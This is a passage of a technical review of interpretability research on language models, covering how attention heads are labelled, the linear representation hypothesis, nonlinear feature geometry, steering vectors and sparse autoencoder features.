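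A correct list of a head's tasks can still omit the range of inputs they cover. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the head appeared to handle them all in the examples the researchers examined. When they tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Nothing in the attention patterns or the feature pairs had indicated this limit.

An attention head can do several jobs more easily than a neuron can, because it can write in many directions and later layers can distinguish its jobs by direction alone. A neuron has only one output vector, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

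In another case, the label "answer selection" was too narrow. Researchers had given it to a head for its work on multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated the head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it, whether that's an answer letter, the sentiment of a review or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single job, but they aren't fully convinced because they can't yet describe the job precisely enough to check it against every example.

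A fourth head they studied followed a clear pattern in a controlled test, but the pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text. For the test, they wrote 185 sentences listing five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one city that didn't belong. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own. In an ordinary passage about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention at "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had added information about Zambia to the vector at "a", so this was another mismatch between places. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. Many other examples from ordinary text didn't clearly fit the pattern, and some weren't about places at all.

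### Learning from examples in the prompt

Even if a head does what its label describes, the behaviour people credit to it may come from elsewhere in the model. Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning compares how well a model predicts early and late tokens in ordinary text. Most researchers now use the term for few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:". An induction head that copies tokens can't supply the answer, because "bad" isn't in the prompt.

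Todd and colleagues proposed a different mechanism. They found a small set of heads whose combined output on such prompts acts as a function vector. Adding this vector to a prompt containing only "good:" makes the model answer "bad". To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then replace one head's output with its average on the unshuffled prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

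In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But function-vector heads also tended to have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile.

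This correlation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the test but kept any head that was also among the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy severely.

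On Olsson and colleagues' measure, by contrast, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger models. Their result therefore holds for the quantity they measured but not for few-shot learning. Model size also matters, since the two kinds of head were about equally important for few-shot learning in the 70-million-parameter model.

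The comparison is somewhat uneven because function-vector heads are chosen for improving few-shot answers, while induction heads are chosen for where they attend on random tokens. One would therefore expect function-vector heads to do better on a few-shot test. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for choosing heads and for testing them, which rules out heads that help only with the tasks used to choose them but doesn't remove this advantage. However, the advantage can't explain why removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random ones.

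Induction heads may still have been necessary earlier in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that the induction score may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. In either case, a label that is accurate at one point in training may be wrong later.

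### Longer texts, new tokens and unusual contexts

An induction head depends on tags from a previous-token head, which can fail on new inputs. Wang and Sato analyse two ways a two-layer model can represent position. With absolute encoding, each position has its own vector, and the previous-token head learns a separate link from each position to the one before it. In their analysis, this link's strength at position $t$ is roughly proportional to $1/t$. Other things being equal, the link is a tenth as strong at position 200 as at position 20, so the model fails to detect patterns late in a text.

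With relative encoding, the head learns a link between each token in the vocabulary and "one position back". This link is equally strong at every position, and in experiments these models handled sequences on which models with absolute encoding failed. But the head has no link for a token that never appeared in training, so induction fails on that token, whereas a model with absolute encoding can still find the previous token. Two models could therefore both have an induction head but fail on different kinds of input. The mathematics describes small models after one idealised training step for each matrix, so it doesn't show how often heads in large models fail in these ways.

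Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer a way to find heads that behave differently in special contexts. They first measure a head's average behaviour on about two million tokens of web text. For a new text $X$ that ends in token $s$, they then predict the head's output as

$$\hat z = \sum_{t \in X} \hat A_{st}\, \mu_t$$

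where $\hat A_{st}$ is the attention that $s$ usually gives to token $t$, rescaled so that the weights add up to one, and $\mu_t$ is the average vector that the head reads from $t$. This prediction, which they call the mean field, depends on which tokens are in the text but not on their order. The deviation is one minus the cosine similarity between the head's real output and the prediction.

Adler and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with this crude prediction for the 1,000 most common tokens in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Until about step 100 of training, the modified models predicted text as well as the originals. They then became less accurate than the originals, and the gap grew quickly from steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form. This agrees with the timing Olsson and colleagues reported.

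In the fully trained GPT-2 Small, several induction heads and name movers are among the heads that deviate most from their average behaviour. The previous-token and duplicate-token heads that supply them with information are among those that deviate least, because they apply the same rule everywhere.

A head can look routine only because the test text rarely requires the task it does. On individual passages of ordinary text, the deviations of GPT-2's induction heads were in the lowest third. When the text repeated a passage word for word, the deviations of four of these heads rose by 0.48 to 0.64, more than those of any other head.

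Similarly, in Gemma-2-2B, four of the 15 heads most predictable on ordinary text were also among the ten that departed furthest from their average behaviour on at least one few-shot task. Adler and colleagues added up the departures of the ten heads selected for a task and injected the sum into prompts that contained no examples. The model then gave the right antonym 76% of the time and the right past tense 93% of the time. Someone who had surveyed the heads only on ordinary text would probably have dismissed those four as uninteresting.

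The injections used ten heads at once, so they don't show that each of the four contributed. One of the four qualified on a task about capital cities, where the injection produced the right answer only 1% of the time. The ranking also averages a head's output over many texts before comparing it with the prediction, which lets differences between texts cancel out. A head may therefore rank as predictable even though its output on any one text is hard to predict.

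### When other heads compensate

Ablating a head may not settle what it does, because other parts of the model may respond to the removal. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers in the name task, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name instead. McGrath and colleagues reported the same kind of self-repair in larger models in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

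Copy suppression causes some of it. With the name movers gone, there is less copying to suppress, so the suppressing heads no longer lower the score of the right name. An invented example shows how this distorts the result. The numbers are contributions to the right name's lead over the wrong one:

| | Name mover | Suppressing head | Backup head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
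| Name mover removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The name mover contributes 3, but removing it lowers the total by only 1. The suppressing head and the backup head each make up for 1 of the lost 3, so each accounts for half of the self-repair. McDougall and colleagues found that two suppressing heads in GPT-2 Small account for 39% of the self-repair among heads after the name movers are removed.

Backup heads normally attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it, and more when the name movers have been removed. McDougall and colleagues tested the most obvious signal for this, the direction in the residual stream that raises the name's score. When they removed that direction from the backup heads' input, most of the heads behaved much as before. These heads seem to respond to some other signal, which nobody has yet identified.

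Any definition of a head's importance has to deal with the fact that heads can compensate for each other. As Kadem and Zheng point out, if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one, so neither has a fixed importance. Compensation might also partly explain why removing induction heads has only a weak effect on few-shot learning, although Yin and Steinhardt removed up to a fifth of all heads, which leaves fewer to compensate.

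Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, distinguish three possible meanings of the claim that a head links a pronoun to its noun. The head may attend from one to the other, the model may do worse when researchers reduce that attention almost to zero, or the model may do better when they raise it to 0.99. The study concentrates on the third meaning, in four translation models with up to nine billion parameters. Some heads improved the translations when the researchers made them attend to any of several relations. The amount of attention a head normally gave a relation did not reliably predict the model's performance, which Maka and colleagues take as a sign that several heads can do the same work. An improvement after raising a head's attention shows that the head could help, but doesn't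 show that the model normally relies on it.

Researchers can reduce the problem by preventing the other heads from reacting. Kamath and colleagues did this in the "Aunt Sally" experiment by freezing the attention of the heads they left alone. This gives a better measure of what the chosen heads contribute in a normal run. To find out what the model will do without those heads, an engineer needs ordinary ablation, which lets the other heads compensate.

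## Features as directions

The residual stream has no built-in units like neurons and attention heads, so researchers describe its contents as directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that the model itself represents features this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current form of the hypothesis to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The survey counts 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a method instead of testing it.

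The strong form of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak form is that some are. One clear counterexample would refute the strong form, but nothing could refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that the feature wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues, who credit the distinction to Smith, conclude that a testable claim has to specify one feature, one model, one layer and one set of texts.

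### Writing, reading and changing a feature

Someone who says that a feature is a direction may mean that the model writes it as a direction, that a linear probe can read it, or that adding a vector changes it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give exact definitions of writing and reading. A layer writes its features linearly if its activation is a sum

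$$x = \sum_i z_i\, a_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the text and $a_i$ is a fixed vector. A probe reads the feature linearly if there is a fixed vector $b_i$ for which $b_i \cdot x$ is close to $z_i$ on every text under consideration.

The vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ needn't point the same way, so a direction that reads a feature accurately can be a poor one for steering it. Suppose a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat then has the activation (1.6, 0.8). Reading it along (1, 0) gives 1.6 for "cat", which is too high because the vector for "happy" has a component of 0.6 in that direction. The probe (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the vector for "happy" and gives the correct value, 1. But adding this probe vector to the activation to strengthen "cat" would also lower the correct reading for "happy" by 0.94.

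Park and colleagues proved in 2024 that reading a feature and changing it use the same direction, given a suitable way of measuring angles. However, Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer, just before the unembedding matrix. In experiments, probes and steering vectors usually work best in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

### More features than dimensions

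A residual stream of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 perpendicular feature directions. A model can represent more features than that if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Cammarata disputes that superposition is what makes neurons hard to read, but some overlap in the residual stream is unavoidable. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write into 4,096 dimensions.

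The smallest example has three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, then using ReLU to turn negative results into zero.

| Active features | Activation | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
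|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a model represents three features in two dimensions, it can read a feature exactly if no other is active. If two are active, each reading is half what it should be, and if all three are active, they cancel out, as if none were. This therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together.

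A more sophisticated method could recover the correct feature strengths in the second row. If at most two features are active and no strength is negative, only A and B at full strength produce (0.5, 0.87). But the method would have to work out which pair is active, and a single dot product can't do that.

Garg and colleagues calculate how much this restriction costs. Suppose there are $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active in any text. If any method of reading is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. If the reading has to be linear, $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and the model can't do much better, because it needs at least about

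$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

In both cases, the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. When the features are read linearly, doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

The number of dimensions needed grows with the square of the number of active features because the features interfere with one another. To keep the total error in a reading below $\epsilon$ with $k$ active features, each may disturb the reading by at most $\epsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has to be around $k^2/\epsilon^2$. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.016, so 20 other features active at full strength add about 0.31 to a reading if they all push it the same way.

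The theorem has to cover this worst case because it requires accurate readings for every possible combination of features. In ordinary text, some features would push the reading up and others down, so a model that tolerates occasional errors could need fewer dimensions. However, those errors may be the important ones for a safety monitor.

### Evidence from probes and steering

Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a small transformer that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to read the colour of the disc on each square were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Probes trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99% accuracy. The players take turns, so a direction for "mine" means "black" on one move and "white" on the next, and no fixed direction for "black" would work. The model represented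 the board linearly, but researchers had to find the right description of the feature before they could show this.

This is encouraging for the hypothesis, but it makes the strong form harder to refute, because whenever a probe fails, a defender can suggest that the researchers chose the wrong feature.

Lee and colleagues list many other cases in language models, including sentiment, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. Merullo and colleagues found that a linear function can turn the vector for a country into the vector for its capital, but can't do the same for companies and their chief executives. It tends to work for pairs that often appear together in the training data. Older work on word vectors found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen", but how well this arithmetic works also depends on the examples. With one set of word vectors, it solved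 75% of such analogies on one test and less than 30% on a larger one.

Steering provides causal evidence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It activates strongly for photographs of the bridge and for descriptions of it in many languages, but only weakly for other bridges. When the researchers held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, and when asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

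This would be hard to explain if the direction had nothing to do with the bridge. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal use, so the experiment doesn't show how the model uses the direction at ordinary strengths.

The weak form of the hypothesis is well supported, then. The strong form has to survive the cases below.

### Days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. This excludes cases where two numbers are just two separate features, as latitude and longitude may be. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another.

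If Monday is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1, each day is about 51.4 degrees further round:

| Day | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.62, but different vertical coordinates. Tilting the horizontal axis by about 13 degrees would give every day a different coordinate along it, but the days would be in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Adding the same vector to each day also can't produce the next day, because moving on by a day is a rotation, which requires both dimensions.

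A probe for a single day would miss all this. Tuesday scores 1 along its own direction, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score lower. A probe with a threshold of 0.8 would detect Tuesday perfectly, and a researcher might well report that Tuesday is a direction.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. However, GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

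*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B calculates months by ordinary addition rather than by moving round the circle. Asked what month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

Researchers took the part of the activation that carries the result of a question about months and patched it into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases, the model produced the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, and it never produced a month. Questions with the same answer gave different numbers if their sums differed. For example, questions whose answer was March could give 3 or 15. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but the patch from that question could still produce 30, so the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to the right month.

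The model uses the circle for months to identify the month in the question, so Engels and colleagues' intervention could work even though the model doesn't calculate by rotation. The model represents the sum on several other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 is four-tenths of the way round. The computation still needs features with more than one dimension, but nobody could have identified the right circles from the shape of the month representations alone.

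### Counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model must track how many characters the line already contains. A linear probe after an early layer predicts this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of its variation. Many researchers would take that as proof that the model represents the count as a direction.

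But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. It took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation between them.

A single line would represent the counts poorly. If they were evenly spaced along it, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, but transformers rescale vectors before using them, which would remove much of that difference. On a curve, the vectors can all be about the same length and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

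The model also has to compare the count with the width of the line, and attention heads compare vectors by their dot products. If the count and width were single numbers, a width of 45 would give a product of 1,800 for a count of 40, 2,025 for 45 and 2,250 for 50, so the product would keep growing rather than peak where the two match. If they are represented as angles, the dot product depends on the difference between them and is largest when they are equal. A head can also rotate one curve slightly, so that the peak comes just before the line is full. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do this, each with a different offset.

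The interventions support their account. Removing the six dimensions seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line. The probe was accurate but misleading about how the model stores and uses the count.

### Codes that use size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that, unlike the circle and the curve, doesn't have its own small set of dimensions. They studied gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps its entire memory in a single vector. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them.

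The smallest networks store each token at a different scale, depending on its position. The number 352 works similarly, storing three digits on one number line and distinguishing them by size. We can change the 5 to an 8 by adding 30, but to read the 5, we first have to take away the 300. The researchers call these onion representations because one has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

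They tested this by trying to replace one stored token with another, using either a separate set of dimensions for each position or a separate scale:

| Size of the network's vector | Success using separate dimensions | Success using separate scales |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks are clear counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis for neural networks in general. They are much weaker evidence about large language models, because the larger networks had room for separate dimensions and used them, and a transformer rescales its activations, which makes their magnitude a less reliable way to store information. The bottom rows also give a reason to be cautious about interventions, since both descriptions predict the results well in the larger networks.

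### How much "linear" still means

The usual reply to the circles is that they are still linear, because each lies in a small flat subspace of the activation space. Engels and colleagues accept this and reject only the claim that the subspace always has one dimension. Olah has argued that having one dimension was never the important part of the hypothesis.

This version keeps much of what made the original useful. Features still add up, a linear probe can still extract the two coordinates of a weekday, and deleting two dimensions could remove the model's information about weekdays. But it drops the idea that one number measures a feature and one vector changes it. Someone who finds the right plane still has to discover that the days form a circle in it.

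The revised claim also means little unless the subspace is small. Any 150 vectors fit into a subspace of 150 dimensions, whatever the model does with them. The character counts are informative because they need only about six dimensions. The onion representations don't fit even the revised claim, because all the positions share the same dimensions and any direction crosses several layers of the onion.

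### Steering along a curve

A steering vector moves the activation in a straight line, which can be a problem if the feature is curved. On the circle of weekdays, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from every day.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the curved and straight routes in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the activation along the curve, the model's answer went from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. When they moved it along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't next to each other. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens became more likely than any proper answer in some tasks.

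Other results agree. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes moving activations that represent a bell curve centred on 300 halfway towards those for one centred on 700. The output should have been a bell curve centred on 500, but the paper reports that it was much more spread out. *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds that, on artificial surfaces, the advantage of a curved route over a straight one grows with the curvature.

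The straight line and the curve end at the same point, so an engineer who wants to turn Monday into Thursday can use the straight line. The difference matters for partial changes. To fit the curve, Wurgaft and colleagues also needed to know all the possible answers and have examples of each, which is easy for weekdays but not for honesty.

### When steering vectors fail

Most behaviours that developers want to steer have no known curve. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how reliable ordinary steering vectors are on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun made a steering vector by averaging, over 250 questions, the difference between Llama 2-7B-Chat's activations with the wanted answer and with the unwanted one.

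On new questions, the resulting vectors made the wanted answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Two measurements on the training examples predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. One is how closely the individual differences align with their average. Suppose two questions have the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but their cosine similarity with it is only 0.32. Both pairs therefore give the same steering vector, although it aligns poorly with each difference in the second pair.

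The other measurement is the distance along the steering vector between the activations for wanted and unwanted answers, relative to the spread within each group. If the groups overlap heavily, no single shift can move most of one group to where the other is.

Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly better than the others. The same behaviours tended to be difficult with all seven, even though the resulting vectors sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

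Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for many behaviours. That is plausible, but the set of questions used to define a behaviour might also mix several behaviours, each with its own direction. The study is evidence against the claim that each behaviour, as defined by its questions, has one direction, but it doesn't establish that the underlying features are curved.

A linear classifier could separate the two groups of activations almost perfectly even for the least steerable behaviours. This is weak evidence that some features can be read but not changed, because the classifier had 1,000 training examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where it could have separated almost any two groups, including random ones.

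### Whether a list of features could be complete

The strong feature hypothesis is the idea that a long enough list of features would fully describe a model. It assumes the strong linear representation hypothesis and adds that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. If it were true, one could check a model's safety by going through the list.

A longer list of features isn't always a better description of a model. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A method that searches for more features could return nine, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". All nine would be easy to label, but the list wouldn't show that the model represents colour and shape separately.

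Some directions may also make no sense in isolation. For example, a program that repeats a step five times keeps a counter. The counter is essential, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so someone who only collected inputs that raise it might never work out what it is for. A transformer could have similar internal variables.

A more basic objection is that citing a feature often postpones the explanation. If a model recognises Arabic with an "Arabic" feature, we still don't know whether that feature depends on the alphabet or on grammar. If it depends on further features, the same question arises for them. At some point, the network has to do something without representing what it is doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit knowledge.

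A chess program may rank one move above another because it has searched through thousands of possible continuations. It stores a score for each move, but no single place in the program holds the reason for the ranking. Likewise, a model could consistently act as if it had a goal without having a direction that represents that goal.

This argument is about what is possible, and language models might do little of this kind of computation. Existing discoveries also remain valid, because a direction that passes causal tests is still evidence about the model. However, the argument does mean that failing to find a direction for something doesn't show that the model lacks it.

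### A thousand animals or fifty attributes

A list of features can fail even if every feature is one-dimensional and a linear probe can read it. For example, a model might know a thousand animals and store them in 50 dimensions, each representing an attribute such as size or furriness. "Elephant" then has its own direction, which is a particular combination of the 50 attributes.

Some parts of the model read the animal directions, and others read the attribute directions. For example, a part that retrieves facts about elephants reads the elephant direction, and a part that predicts that a furry animal will bother people with allergies reads the furriness direction.

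If we describe the activations as a sum of animals, the part of the model that retrieves facts about elephants has one connection, but the part that deals with allergies has up to a thousand. If we describe them as a sum of attributes, the allergy part has one connection and the elephant part has 50. Including all 1,050 features at full strength would count everything twice, because the animals alone add up to the whole activation and so do the attributes. Halving them all would fix the total, but then both parts of the model would look complicated.

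Arguably, only the attributes are real features here, because the model can't represent an elephant separately from what elephants are like. If it later learned something new about elephants, the combination of attributes might change, and older parts of the model would keep using the old one. But part of the model does use the elephant direction, and describing that part only in terms of attributes makes it hard to recognise. The disagreement is partly about what should count as a feature.

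The example is invented, and it is unknown how often real models are like this. The character counts come close, since Gurnee and colleagues could describe them either as a curve or as ten features, each active over a range of counts. They found the features useful for discovering the mechanism and the curve simpler for explaining it. Another approach starts with the computations and identifies the directions each one reads from and writes to. Bushnaq and colleagues do this by splitting weight matrices into simple pieces, and their method could in principle find both the animals and the attributes in the invented model.

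## Lists of features found by sparse autoencoders

Whether a model stores animals or attributes, researchers first have to find the directions it uses to represent them. There may be many thousands of these directions, most of which nobody has thought of, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to produce a list of candidates.

An SAE takes an activation $x$ from one place in the model, often the residual stream, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from the list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard equations:

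$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, computes one number for each entry on the list, and the function $\sigma$ turns most of these numbers into zeros. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each entry's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its number and adds up the results. In the simplest design, training adjusts both to minimise

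$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many entries at once, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ to balance the two. A common variant, TopK, instead keeps only the $k$ largest numbers. Leask and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 Small rewrite activations of 768 numbers using lists of 768 to 98,304 entries, with around 40 active at a time.

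Training doesn't name the entries, so researchers collect texts that activate an entry and ask a language model what the texts have in common. They then test this explanation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a test in which a language model receives the explanation and some texts with marked tokens, and has to identify where the marks match the tokens that activate the entry. A good score is evidence that the explanation describes those texts.

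Calling the entries in these lists features assumes that the model itself represents and uses them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested the hope that SAEs could supply the full list of features needed to check a model's safety. Leask and colleagues call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning no entry splits into simpler ones.

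### Different runs, different lists

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, which suggests that there is no single correct list. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. In Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE, 42% were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, 30% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

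Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher with only the second SAE might never have known to look for it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only the decoder vectors. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features matter less on average. Removing them did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. Many unstable features respond to spelling or punctuation,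 and the explanations of 39% of them mention substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

The unstable features from different runs also occupy much the same region of the activation space, which suggests that the SAEs often find the same structure but divide it differently. Suppose some activations vary within a plane, as those for the weekdays do. One SAE could represent the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. Both sets represent the plane exactly, but no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so none would count as shared.

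Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 features pointing in unrelated directions and 20 confined to one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but the 20 in only about a quarter of the runs. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

Stability also depends on the SAE's design. With the simple penalty in the formula above, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but the SAE accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar number of active features. Pooling the features from several runs and keeping those that recur gave a more stable list with nearly the same accuracy. However, a stable list may not match the features the model uses, because similar SAEs could all share the same error.

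### Longer lists

Lists of different lengths also contain different features. Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one to see whether the reconstruction improved. Some did improve it, so the smaller SAE had missed information altogether. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in an SAE half the size had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

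Other features in the larger SAEs combined several features from smaller ones, much as "red triangle" combines a colour and a shape. To separate these combinations, the researchers trained another SAE on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It split "Albert Einstein" into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split "Android", the operating system, into directions for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

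The parts are plausible, and a language model that saw only their descriptions picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts account for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest might be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, so these results are better evidence that the features have parts than that they consist only of those parts.

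### What the list leaves out

Even a large SAE doesn't reproduce the activations exactly, and the share of variation it explains can be a very poor estimate of the share of features it has found. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the right number of entries.

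All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so training does little to make an SAE find them. The artificial directions were random, and a real model's may be easier to separate. Even so, a low average error is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features behind a rare behaviour.

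A list can also include a feature that fails to respond when it should. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on a task where the model names a word's first letter. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was inactive on the word "short", although the model can spell "short". A different feature, which responds to "short" and its variants, was active instead.

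The specific feature had absorbed the general feature for the first letter S. The specific feature's direction included a small component of the direction for S, and it was active strongly enough to supply about as much of that direction as the general feature normally does. Ablating the specific feature made the model worse at naming the first letter, but the ablation had no significant effect when the researchers removed the S component beforehand.

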